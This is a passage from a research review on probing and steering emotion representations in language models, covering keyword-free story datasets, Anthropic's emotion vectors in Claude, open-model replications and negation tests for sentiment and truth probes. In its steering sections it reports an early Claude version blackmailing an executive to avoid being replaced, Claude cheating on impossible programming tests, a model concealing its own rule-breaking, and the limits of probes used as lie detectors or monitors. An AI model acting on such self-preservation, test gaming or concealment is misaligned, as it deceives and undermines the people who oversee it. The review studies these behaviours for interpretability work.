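Keeman's conclusion depends on how a successful patch is defined. The paper defines it as one that moves the answer towards the source's emotion. By this definition, patching a rage text into a grief story succeeds when the model's answer moves towards "rage", so the patch carried a particular emotion. The conclusion requires the opposite definition, in which a patch succeeds when the model answers "grief". The paper uses both definitions without reconciling them, so the result is weak evidence for two separate mechanisms. Patching in an activation from a neutral text would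 be a useful control, because it should carry no general emotion signal.

The location of the patch is another problem. The best results in Llama 3 8B came at layer 26 of 32, where replacing the last token's activation may simply replace the answer. Maheswaran and Desarkar had high success only when they patched the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. They say that changing the model's answer essentially requires rewriting this stream in the later layers, where the model prepares its output.

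### AIPsy-Affect and its matched pairs

A month later, Keeman (2026) released a larger collection of 480 texts in *AIPsy-Affect*, which includes the earlier stories. It has 192 keyword-free emotional stories, 192 neutral versions of them, 48 moderately emotional stories and 48 vivid neutral ones. The emotional stories cover the same eight emotions and six topics, such as financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. The paper reports no new probe results.

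Each emotional story has a matched neutral version that keeps the characters, setting, objects and approximate length but replaces whatever made the situation emotional with something routine. In one rage story, a father has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother signed the six withdrawals, each just small enough to avoid being reported. The week of the last withdrawal, the brother sat at the father's table and advised him to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

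In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by four percent, his brother co-signed the account when it opened, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The father picks up his phone to check the account online, then updates a spreadsheet. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

Keeman banned the name of the target emotion from each story, along with its close synonyms, related forms and phrases such as "lost his temper". Three existing tools then served as checks:

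- VADER scores how positive or negative a text is from a list of words and some simple rules.
- The NRC Emotion Lexicon, the EmoLex list that Sosea and Caragea used, also marks words as positive or negative.
- A version of DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, assigns one of seven labels after training on emotion data.

According to Keeman, VADER and the NRC lexicon see only situational vocabulary, while the classifier detects that a story is emotional but not which emotion it conveys. The test statistics suggest a smaller difference between the tools. Keeman compared the emotional and neutral texts with the Mann–Whitney U test, whose statistic converts directly into an AUROC:

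AUROC = U / (*n*₁ · *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, both 192. For VADER, U is 11,500.5, which gives 0.31. This means the emotional text has the more positive score in 31% of random pairs, so ranking texts by how negative they are gives an AUROC of 0.69. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the share of negative words in the NRC lexicon and 0.73 for the classifier's probability that a text is emotional. VADER, a simple sentiment list, thus separates the two groups almost as well as the classifier.

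The classifier identified the right emotion in only 5.2% of the keyword-free stories, compared with 82.5% of the texts from crowd-enVENT. BERT's accuracy also collapsed on the GoEmotions comments, but those had been rewritten until BERT failed, which Keeman didn't do with the stories and this classifier.

But an accuracy of 5.2% is well below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven labels, which suggests that a lack of information isn't the only cause. The classifier gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional. The rest probably went to a "neutral" label, in which case the classifier must often have answered "neutral", which is always wrong for these stories. Much of the probability it gave to emotion labels went to disgust, whatever the story's actual emotion.

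Keeman also had to match seven labels to eight emotions, and the paper doesn't explain how. Vigilance, for example, has no obvious counterpart among the usual basic emotions. This mismatch can't account for the whole gap, because the classifier could not have scored 82.5% on the crowd-enVENT texts if more than one of the eight equally common emotions had lacked a label. The low score therefore shows that this classifier depends heavily on wording like crowd-enVENT's. It is little evidence about probes trained on the stories themselves, which distinguished the eight emotions quite well in the first paper.

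### Emotions and the events that cause them

Keeman argues that if a model's activations distinguish an emotional story from its neutral version, emotion keywords can't be the reason. The stories were written without such keywords, so this is right as long as none slipped through. But the activations could differ even if the model isn't representing emotion, because the two versions also describe different events in different words.

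VADER's result illustrates this concern, but Keeman replies that VADER picked up the events rather than the emotions. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words it recognised in the keyword-free texts names an emotion, and the most frequent include "hand", "block" and "clean". VADER also gave most of the emotions the wrong sign, scoring amazement at −0.45 and grief slightly above zero.

This is a good answer to the objection that emotion words leaked into the stories, but a probe can learn "withdrawal" or "died" as a cue just as easily as "furious". VADER was not trained on these stories, so a word-counting classifier trained on them would probably separate them from the neutral versions better than VADER's 0.69. That baseline would show how much of the probes' near-perfect score the vocabulary could explain.

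Style could also be a cue. The rage story about the college fund ends with three five-word sentences, while its neutral version ends with one 24-word sentence. If tense scenes generally have shorter sentences, a probe could separate the two groups by sentence length. One pair can't establish a pattern, but comparing sentence lengths across the published texts would show whether there is one.

The emotional stories all involve high stakes, such as a theft, a threat or a death, while the neutral versions have none, so a probe for stakes would score as well as a probe for emotion. It would help to test stories that separate the two, such as one about a surgeon calmly performing a dangerous operation or a child crying over a broken biscuit. The results for eight emotions are harder to explain by stakes alone, because all eight involve high stakes. But a probe could still score well on rage and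 grief by distinguishing a theft from a death. Readers infer emotions from events similarly, so this isn't obviously a shortcut. It would be one if the probe also classified a story as grief when the character feels relief at the death.

Keeman acknowledges some of these limits. Admiration and amazement stories may simply be more engaging than their neutral versions, and loathing stories may contain dehumanising language that models associate with disgust. Keeman recommends that researchers check whether their results depend on these emotions.

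One person wrote all the stories, so a probe could also learn that author's habits, such as a typical way of portraying rage. No panel of independent readers has confirmed that the stories convey the intended emotions. Keeman's replies include the lexicon checks, the range of topics and the public release of the texts. Keeman also argues that the probes' near-perfect scores confirm that the stories are emotionally significant to models. This argument is circular, because the scores are evidence about emotion only if the stories differ from the neutral texts only in emotion. Keeman plans a validation study with several clinicians, which would address the problem more directly.

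The second paper reuses the first one's stories and has the same author, so it isn't an independent replication. Maheswaran and Desarkar provide a partial independent check. One of their datasets is a "hidden" version of crowd-enVENT, apparently with the emotion words masked. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe for six emotions scored 82% on the original texts and 75% on the hidden ones when the prompt included solved examples, and 73% and 67% without any instruction. The vectors derived from texts written by a language model scored 93% on both versions in the pairwise test. These results are consistent with Keeman's finding that emotion words account for only part of a probe's accuracy. However, the phrases around a masked word may still give it away.

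## Anthropic's emotion vectors and the checks on them

Keeman's probes covered eight emotions. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a study of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) derived vectors for these words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also checked whether the vectors respond to more than surface features, for example by changing a single word or number in a prompt.

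### Building the vectors

The method has four steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories for every combination of the 171 emotions and 100 topics, which makes 205,200 stories.
2. The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
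4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main directions in which those activations vary (the principal components). They removed enough of these directions from each vector to cover half of the variation in the neutral dialogues.

If **m**ₑ is the average activation for emotion *e*, **m** is the average over all emotions, and **p**₁, **p**₂ and so on are the neutral directions, each of length 1, the last two steps are

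**v**ₑ = **m**ₑ − **m**

cleaned **v**ₑ = **v**ₑ − Σ (**v**ₑ · **p**ₖ) **p**ₖ

The third step gives the same kind of direction as the simplest linear probe, so any feature that is more common in the stories for one emotion than in the rest becomes part of that emotion's vector. The fourth step can remove such a feature only if it also varies among the neutral dialogues. These cover topics like programming, history and practical advice, so the step probably can't remove mentions of a racing heart. Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step reduced token-to-token noise and that their main findings held without it.

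### What the stories could contain

Claude was prompted never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. This rule is looser than Keeman's, which also excluded descriptions of what a character feels.

Claude could still name other emotions. In one of the published "nervous" stories a character is "exasperated", which is one of the 171 words, and in a "desperate" story a man sees fear on a woman's face. Claude could also use stock body language. Four of the five published "surprised" stories mention a slack jaw or an open mouth, and in two of the five "nervous" stories a character wipes sweaty palms on jeans. A vector could encode these phrases as easily as the word "furious".

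Negation may be another cue. The word "couldn't" appears in three of the five "desperate" stories, while none of the five "calm" ones contains a negative contraction. Ten stories are far too few to establish a pattern, but desperate characters would plausibly be unable to do things more often than calm ones.

The topics, at least, are the same for every emotion, so a vector can't simply detect stories about eviction or divorce.

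### Changing the dose

The researchers first tested the vectors by giving Claude 12 prompts that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone whose dog has just died. The vector for the suggested emotion generally responded most strongly. But these prompts differ in nearly every word, so the researchers also wrote templates in which only a number changes.

In one prompt, a user says they feel great, have just taken a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and are no longer in pain, then asks for help getting more Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. At the changed digit, the activation of the "terrified" vector shows no clear difference between the doses in the early layers. In later layers the vector is more active for the higher dose, and the difference peaks at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before Claude's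 reply.

This rules out almost every cue discussed so far, because both versions have the same emotion words, punctuation, question and length. The digit itself is an unlikely cue because the early layers barely respond to it, but a prompt in which 8,000 is harmless would be a useful control.

However, the check doesn't distinguish a vector for fear from a vector for danger, which would pass just as well. The user is cheerful, and nobody in the prompt is terrified. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves interpret the activation on the user's words as the model's assessment of the situation, not the speaker's emotion.

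### Changing the opening

In another pair of prompts, a user says that married life has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words and asks what to do. Early layers respond mainly to the word "good" or "hard" and show little difference afterwards. In late layers, the "happy" vector stays somewhat more active throughout the party description in the "good" version, and the gap becomes very large at the colon before the reply.

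The vector's activation at the colon can't come from nearby words or the question mark, which are the same in both prompts. It could still come from the word "good". Attention heads can copy information from earlier tokens, as the heads in GPT-2 did with actors' names, so a model could carry a keyword forward without working out what it means for the party. The same applies to a test with 16 sentences that each describe two people with different emotions. When the text refers back to one of them, that person's emotion becomes active again in the later layers, but the text has already named that emotion, so the model could be copying it.

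### Adding "not"

The researchers also compared messages in which a user says they are feeling an emotion with versions in which the user says they are not. At the emotion word, the vector's activation in early layers is about equal in both versions. By the late layers, it has dropped to near zero in the negated version but remains strongly positive in the other.

So in the late layers the vector can't depend on the emotion word alone, but a probe that reads an early layer at that word could easily classify "not happy" as happy. Even the early layers distinguish the two versions at the word "now", which ends the user's statement, while only later layers do so at the colon before the reply.

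The check does not show whether "not" lowers the score wherever it appears. Sentences such as "I'm not just happy, I'm thrilled" would help test this, because they contain "not" but still express the emotion.

### Reading before or after the user's turn ends

It also matters whose emotion a vector measures. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the emotion they expected in Claude's reply. In one, the user casually mentions sharp chest pains and is sure they are nothing to worry about. All eight prompts end with the same question, "What do you think?"

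They measured the vectors at the full stop before that question, at the colon after "Assistant", and averaged over the first 20 tokens of the reply. The values in the reply had a correlation of 0.59 with those at the full stop and 0.87 with those at the colon. Squaring these correlations shows that the values at the full stop account for about 35% of the variation in the reply values, and those at the colon for about 76%.

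The colon is the same token in every prompt, so the token itself can't explain the differences between prompts. The result also suggests that the vectors at this position mostly reflect the reply Claude is about to write. The same may be partly true of Keeman's probes, which are also applied to the last token before an answer.

The gap between 0.59 and 0.87 is hard to interpret exactly because there were only eight prompts. The colon is also closer to the reply than the full stop is, which could in itself make its activations more similar to the reply's. The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight prompts, presumably because Claude tends to answer kindly. If the researchers pooled all the emotions to calculate the correlation, a vector that is always high at both the colon and the reply would raise it without distinguishing between prompts.

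### A trained probe that failed on ordinary documents

Sofroniew and colleagues also describe a probe that didn't work. They wanted to know whether Claude tracks a speaker's emotion continuously, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. They generated dialogues for five such conditions and trained a logistic regression to distinguish 15 emotions.

On held-out dialogues, the probe's accuracy was between 71% and 83% in four conditions and 39% in the fifth, in which the speaker discusses a neutral topic without expressing the emotion. Guessing would give 6.7%. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, the probe's scores were very low, and the passages with the highest scores contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that the probe may have overfitted to peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

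One would expect this from shortcut learning, although the researchers didn't identify a particular cue. The held-out dialogues came from the same generator as the training dialogues, so they couldn't reveal the problem. The story-based vectors did better on ordinary documents, where their highest scores fell on text expressing the right emotion.

### Emotions or the situations that go with them

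Sofroniew and colleagues say their vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds", and elsewhere mention details of the settings used to elicit an emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that this understates the problem. A desperate character usually has few options and little time. If a model represents these circumstances, a vector derived from stories about desperate characters will pick them up, whether or not the model also represents desperation.

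Using the same 100 topics for every emotion only partly controls for differences in content, because Claude invented circumstances to suit the emotion. One topic is finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the "desperate" version, Claude added that the man who finds it has bounced a rent cheque, lost his phone service and come to pawn his belongings as a last resort.

Peiris bases most of the case on Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. In tasks the model couldn't complete, the "desperate" vector rose while it was stuck and fell when it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one episode, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this odd if the vectors track emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with a wrong proof,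 so this doesn't favour either explanation.

A second finding is harder to explain in terms of emotion. Adding negative emotion vectors made the model less likely to take destructive actions, and so did adding a vector for the personality trait "perfectionist". Peiris suggests that both kinds of vector put the model in a context that calls for caution. That would explain the similarity, but they could also have the same effect for different reasons.

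Peiris proposes measuring emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed its own rule-breaking. The system card analyses these episodes only with sparse autoencoder features and verbal descriptions of activations. If the concealment features were active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, the emotion vectors would be missing something important, and that would be a good reason not to rely on them for monitoring. That result wouldn't show that the "desperate" vector tracks a lack of options, because a vector can measure desperation accurately and still miss concealment.

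### What steering can settle

To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations while it runs. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. (The final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful.)

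| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

These blackmail rates are for a change equal to 5% of the typical size of the model's activations. Sofroniew and colleagues also gave Claude seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude cheated in about 5% of runs when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at twice the strength used in the blackmail test, and in about 70% when they added it at that same doubled strength.

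Such results help show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. The direction influences behaviour, and the effect depends on which vector the researchers add. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, while adding "desperate" raised it, so the rise is not a general result of disturbing the model or making it more negative.

Steering with the "desperate" vector can't show what the vector represents. If desperation and a lack of options occur together in the stories, steering adds both, and either one could raise the blackmail rate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to steer separately with a vector from stories about desperate people with plenty of options and one from stories about calm people with none.

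In the programming tests, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating without any visible sign of desperation in Claude's text, whereas subtracting the "calm" vector led to outbursts in capital letters. Peiris argues that a real desperation vector should produce visibly desperate behaviour, but this isn't obvious, as desperate people can stay composed. The vector makes words such as "desperate" and "urgent" more likely, but it evidently also changes what Claude does when those words don't appear, which counts against the simpler suspicion that it only makes the model write emotional words.

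### Replications on open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers have repeated parts of the study on open models. For *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories with the same prompt. Hollowell then derived the vectors from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training. In a sample of 300 stories, Hollowell judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and that none used its name or an obvious variant. Nobody else checked these judgments.

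Both studies compare the vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). In Claude, the direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates with valence at 0.81, and the next correlates with arousal at 0.66. Hollowell found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in Gemma, although the arousal result depended on the layer and the set of emotions.

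Hollowell then looked at the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model uses any context. They already contained much of the same structure, with a correlation of 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal, so individual words explain a good part of the valence result. Sofroniew and colleagues expected this, and treat the arrangement of the emotion vectors as a sanity check.

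The vectors don't behave like simple keyword detectors, however. When a document contained the emotion word, the vector's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that carry no concept of their own. In the examples for "desperate" and "surprised", the highlighted words included negative contractions. The vectors may have picked up negation as a cue from the stories, but a peak on such a token doesn't prove that the token is the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues gave the same warning about full stops.

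Claude wrote both Hollowell's stories and Anthropic's, so a habit in its writing could affect both. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of the story writer directly. They had two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then derived vectors from both models using both sets of stories. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

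| Model that reads the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence pattern hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but the arousal pattern does. Both models show a much clearer arousal pattern with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't come from each model handling its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, the arousal direction may partly reflect how often a story mentions physical signs such as a pounding heart.

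The choice of layer also matters. With Apertus's stories, the valence correlation in Gemma-4-E4B fell close to zero by layer 18 of 42 and only partly recovered. Anyone who followed Anthropic in using a layer two thirds of the way through the model would have found little trace of valence.

### Removing neutral components from other vectors

The fourth step of Anthropic's method is meant to remove features unrelated to emotion. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. They derived vectors for eight emotions from labelled GoEmotions comments and the neutral components from comments labelled neutral.

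Removing the neutral components made the vectors much better at identifying emotions. Averaged over all layers, AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. But when Khan and colleagues trained a probe to classify a text's sentiment as positive or negative from its eight emotion scores, removing these components slightly lowered accuracy in all four tests.

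| Sentiment probe accuracy | Original vectors | Neutral components removed |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2), 0.5B | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2), 3B | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Tweets (TweetEval), 0.5B | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| Tweets (TweetEval), 3B | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The two results are compatible. An unwanted component can dominate each individual emotion score, but a trained probe can combine the eight scores so that the component largely cancels out. Removing it in advance then doesn't help and may discard useful information.

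In the layers that Khan and colleagues used, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variation among neutral comments. They don't identify what it represents, but it may be text length, because language models often have a very large activation at the first token, and its weight in a text's average depends on how many tokens follow. If so, much of the improvement in AUROC would come from removing a length cue. Cues from emotion words and negations, which probably vary along other directions, would mostly remain.

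Removing the neutral components from the emotion vectors also affected steering. Khan and colleagues combined the vectors into one direction from negative to positive emotions and added it to the activations. With the neutral components removed, this direction shifted the models' sentiment judgments more than any of 50 random directions did. With the original vectors, it never shifted them more than the strongest random direction did.

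Khan and colleagues then compared deleting the emotion directions with deleting random directions, adjusted so that both changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, deleting the original emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 points more than deleting random ones in the smaller model and by 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The emotion directions also contained 41% to 67% of a direction derived from sentiment labels, compared with about 1% or less for random directions. The effect on tweets could therefore come from general positive or negative sentiment, and the researchers don't claim to have found a mechanism specific to emotion.

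## Negated sentences as a test of probes

Negation can cause two kinds of error in an emotion probe. The probe may treat "not" as a sign of a particular emotion, much as natural language inference classifiers treated "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Or it may ignore the "not" in "not happy" and label the text as happy. Both errors are hard to detect with ordinary test sets, so researchers have built sentences whose correct label depends on combining "not" with the words it negates. Most of this work concerns sentiment or factual truth, and only some of it applies to emotions.

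Both effects can be small in ordinary data such as tweets. *An Empirical Analysis of the Role of Amplifiers, Downtoners, and Negations* (Strohm and Klinger, 2018) used hashtags in tweets, such as #happy or #sad, as emotion labels. In its test set of 480,000 tweets, 23% of the sad tweets contained a negation, compared with 8% of the joyful ones. With equal numbers of sad and joyful tweets, a rule that labels tweets with a negation "sad" and the rest "joyful" would be right about 58% of the time.

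Strohm and Klinger trained a classifier on counts of single words, which don't show whether "not" applied to "happy". They then marked up to two words after each negation as negated, so that the "happy" in "not happy" counted as a different word. On tweets with a negation, this raised macro F1 only from 0.472 to 0.487. A probe that doesn't account for negation might therefore score almost as well on a test set like this one as a probe that does.

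### Labels that depend on two words at once

A stricter test uses sentences whose labels can't be predicted from the adjective or the negation alone. The blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) describes such a test for sentiment. "Wonderful" is positive and "terrible" is negative, and adding "not" reverses the label. The label is an exclusive-or, because a sentence is negative if it has a negative adjective or a negation, but not both. The table shows how well three simple rules do when the four combinations of adjective and negation are equally common.

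| Text | Correct label | Adjective only | Negation only | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | positive | positive | positive |
| not wonderful | negative | positive | negative | negative |
| terrible | negative | negative | positive | negative |
| not terrible | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Accuracy | | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The rule in the last column answers "positive" only if the adjective is positive and there is no negation. No other linear rule on these two features can do better. Let *a* be +1 for a positive adjective and −1 for a negative one, and let *n* be +1 with a negation and −1 without. A linear rule answers "positive" when

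w₁a + w₂n + b > 0

The scores for "wonderful" and "not terrible" add up to 2b, and so do the scores for "not wonderful" and "terrible". For the probe to classify all four groups correctly, the first sum would have to be positive and the second negative. The sums are equal, so the probe must get at least one group wrong.

Readers could easily mistake 75% accuracy for partial understanding of negation. AUROC avoids this problem because it is exactly 0.5 for every linear rule on the two features. Logistic regression trained on groups of equal size doesn't reach 75%, because its best fit gives both features a weight of zero.

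The errors also show which words a probe relies on. A probe that ignores "not" gets every plain sentence right and every negated one wrong. If it relies only on "not", labeling sentences that contain the word negative and all others positive, it gets sentences with positive adjectives right and those with negative adjectives wrong.

Another safeguard is to give credit only when the probe gets all four versions right, which none of the rules in the table ever does. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reports a similar all-or-nothing score for CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations and edited versions of those passages. RoBERTa answered 54.1% of the individual questions correctly, but was right about the original passage and all three edited versions only 13.6% of the time.

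### What a probe can read at the embedding layer

Leung trained probes on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, using the average activation over all tokens. The first set of sentences used positive and negative adjectives in fixed templates, without negations. The adjectives in the 48 test sentences did not appear in the training sentences, but the probe was still 100% accurate at the embedding layer and stayed above about 96% in all later layers.

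A probe's success at the embedding layer shows very little about the model's processing. That layer holds only a fixed vector for each token, so the probe can only use which words are present. It can still succeed on adjectives it wasn't trained on, because words with similar meanings, such as "glorious" and "wonderful", have similar vectors. An emotion probe trained on texts full of emotion words would probably succeed at the embedding layer for the same reason.

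With the exclusive-or labels, accuracy was 50% at the embedding layer. It was 59%, 64% and 56% at the next three layers, then rose through 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% to 100% at the eighth. A probe trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance throughout, so the real probe wasn't simply memorising its training sentences. The model must have combined the adjective with the negation somewhere in these layers.

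The test had only 64 sentences, so the standard error near chance is about six points, and the first three values may be mostly noise. Leung also points out that the curve shows where the combined label becomes readable, not which components combine the words. The model may not use the combined label, either. A network with random weights also mixes information from different tokens, so running the same probe on an untrained copy of Gemma would be a useful control.

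A probe that fails at the embedding layer but succeeds at a later layer cannot be relying on single words. If a probe already succeeds at the embedding layer, single words are enough for this test set, but the model may still represent something more in later layers. Testing this would require a harder test set.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

The best-documented failure of probes on negation involves classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained such a classifier on a model's activations, and it was highly accurate. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this method and a second one on LLaMA 30B and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". The classifier was trained only on statements without negation, and it failed when they inserted "not". They concluded that it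 had learned something that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) suggests that a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect plausible wording. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, even in "Paris is not in France", which is false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B gave it was 0.85 for plain statements about the locations of cities, but −0.63 for the same statements with "not". A probe that detected only plausible wording would therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than chance on the negated ones.

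Marks and Tegmark also plotted the activations of Llama 2 13B for plain statements and statements negated with "not". In early layers, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for the two kinds. The two directions were roughly at right angles in later layers and lined up in still later ones. A probe trained only on plain statements could therefore give reversed, random or correct answers on negated statements, depending on its layer.

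Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a simple model. It approximates the activation of a statement as

activation ≈ topic average + τ·**t**_G + τ·p·**t**_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector **t**_G is a general truth direction. The vector **t**_P points from false to true for plain statements and from true to false for negated ones.

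The product τ·p is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have the value +1. So **t**_P is the direction a probe would use if it ignored negation. Truth is the exclusive-or of τ·p and negation, as in Leung's sentences.

The model explains why training on plain statements fails. In those statements the two directions always occur together, so a probe based on the difference between class averages has the direction **t**_G + **t**_P. On negated statements, the gap between its scores for true and false ones is proportional to

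(**t**_G + **t**_P)·(**t**_G − **t**_P) = |**t**_G|² − |**t**_P|²

This is the same expression as for a curiosity probe whose curious training texts all had question marks. If **t**_G and **t**_P are equally long, the probe cannot separate true from false negated statements. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels **t**_P and leaves **t**_G.

In Llama 3 8B, **t**_G separated true from false statements, both plain and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, **t**_P had an AUROC close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, as the model predicts.

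Bürger and colleagues built a truth classifier from these findings. They first estimated **t**_G and, separately, a direction that distinguishes plain from negated statements. They then projected each activation onto these two directions and trained a logistic regression on the two resulting numbers. The second number helps because plain and negated statements need slightly different thresholds.

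| Accuracy | New method | Ordinary logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Statements on new topics | 93.9% | 94.6% |
| Lies and honest replies in role-play | 93.8% | 79% |

Both classifiers were trained on plain and negated statements. On new topics, the ordinary classifier did as well as the new method, so training on both kinds of statement seems to solve most of the problem with negation. The new method was clearly better on role-play, such as Llama playing an estate agent who hides a termite problem, but this test had only 104 replies.

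Other cues remain after negation is balanced. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. Balancing negation also does not make a truth probe reliable in general. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on single statements or short conversations did very poorly on longer conversations where the lie came before the end. Research published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that lie-detecting probes also did much worse on models trained to lie.

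The lesson about training data should also apply to emotion. If every training text that contains "happy" describes someone who is happy, a probe can label those texts correctly without taking "not" into account. The two-direction model applies less well, because it assumes that negation reverses the label exactly. Negating a true statement makes it false, but someone who is not happy isn't necessarily sad.

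### Models that answer as if "not" were missing

A probe's mistakes with negation may also come from mistakes the language model itself makes. *How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open models with about seven billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by one word, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The test compared the scores each model gave to two possible next words, here "frog" and "dog", so guessing would be right half the time.

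The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the prompts with "indeed" but in only 45% to 58% of those with "not". There is good evidence that they weren't choosing at random in the second case, even though the result is close to chance. Replacing "indeed" with "not" shifted the model's preference towards the correct negated answer in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the shift was often too small to overcome the model's preference for "frog".

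Negation still had some effect on the models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B was right on 95% of the prompts with "indeed" and 50.5% of the negated ones. If "not" had made no difference, it would have been right on only about 5% of the negated prompts. Its near-chance accuracy therefore comes from a response to "not" that is offset by a bias towards the affirmative answer.

Blocking attention in the later layers provides further evidence of this bias. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers restricted the attention heads to the first token and the current one. This raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69%, which suggests that those heads had biased the results towards the affirmative answer. The gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they report the best result over all starting layers.

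The bias also appears during training. OLMo 2, one of the six models, has published checkpoints from different stages of training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply at first, then rose and levelled off. An untrained model should prefer each word about equally often, so the early fall suggests that the model learned to associate amphibians with frogs before it learned to give "not" enough weight.

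The researchers' scoring method probably understates the models' ability. "Dog" is only one of many animals that aren't amphibians, while "frog" is closely tied to the prompt. When they averaged over several right and wrong answers, accuracy on the negated prompts improved greatly.

The same paper suggests why the choice of layer matters for probes. By the fourth layer, a linear classifier could detect almost perfectly whether "not" came before a phrase like "an amphibian", based on the activation at the end of the phrase. A probe on these early layers could therefore easily pick up negation as a cue. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention layers that matter most for the correct answer come later, around layer 14. Their output favours words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

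Another language model found such a word in more than 80% of the prompts. The test was lenient, because a prompt passed if even one of the top ten words at any of nine layers was suitable. The experiments make it plausible that a model could represent "not happy" as something more specific than "happy" plus "not", although they don't include emotions.

### "Not happy" does not always mean "sad"

Strohm and Klinger studied which emotions negated emotion words express in tweets. They identified emotion words using the NRC lexicon and fitted weights for how strongly each kind of word, negated or not, indicated each of six emotions. Negated joy words indicated sadness (weight 1.2) and disgust (0.7), and negated sadness words indicated joy (1.0). "Not happy" was closer to sadness than to anger.

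Fear and surprise did not reverse in this way. One reason is that people use fear hashtags when they encourage others, as in "Don't worry, let God take control. #worry". The hashtag names an emotion that the writer is trying to dispel, so part of the result for fear comes from the labelling. Another reason is that many negated surprise words occur in comparisons such as "no party like a birthday party", which don't deny surprise. The weights for negated words were also smaller overall, which Strohm and Klinger take to mean that some negated emotion words express no emotion.

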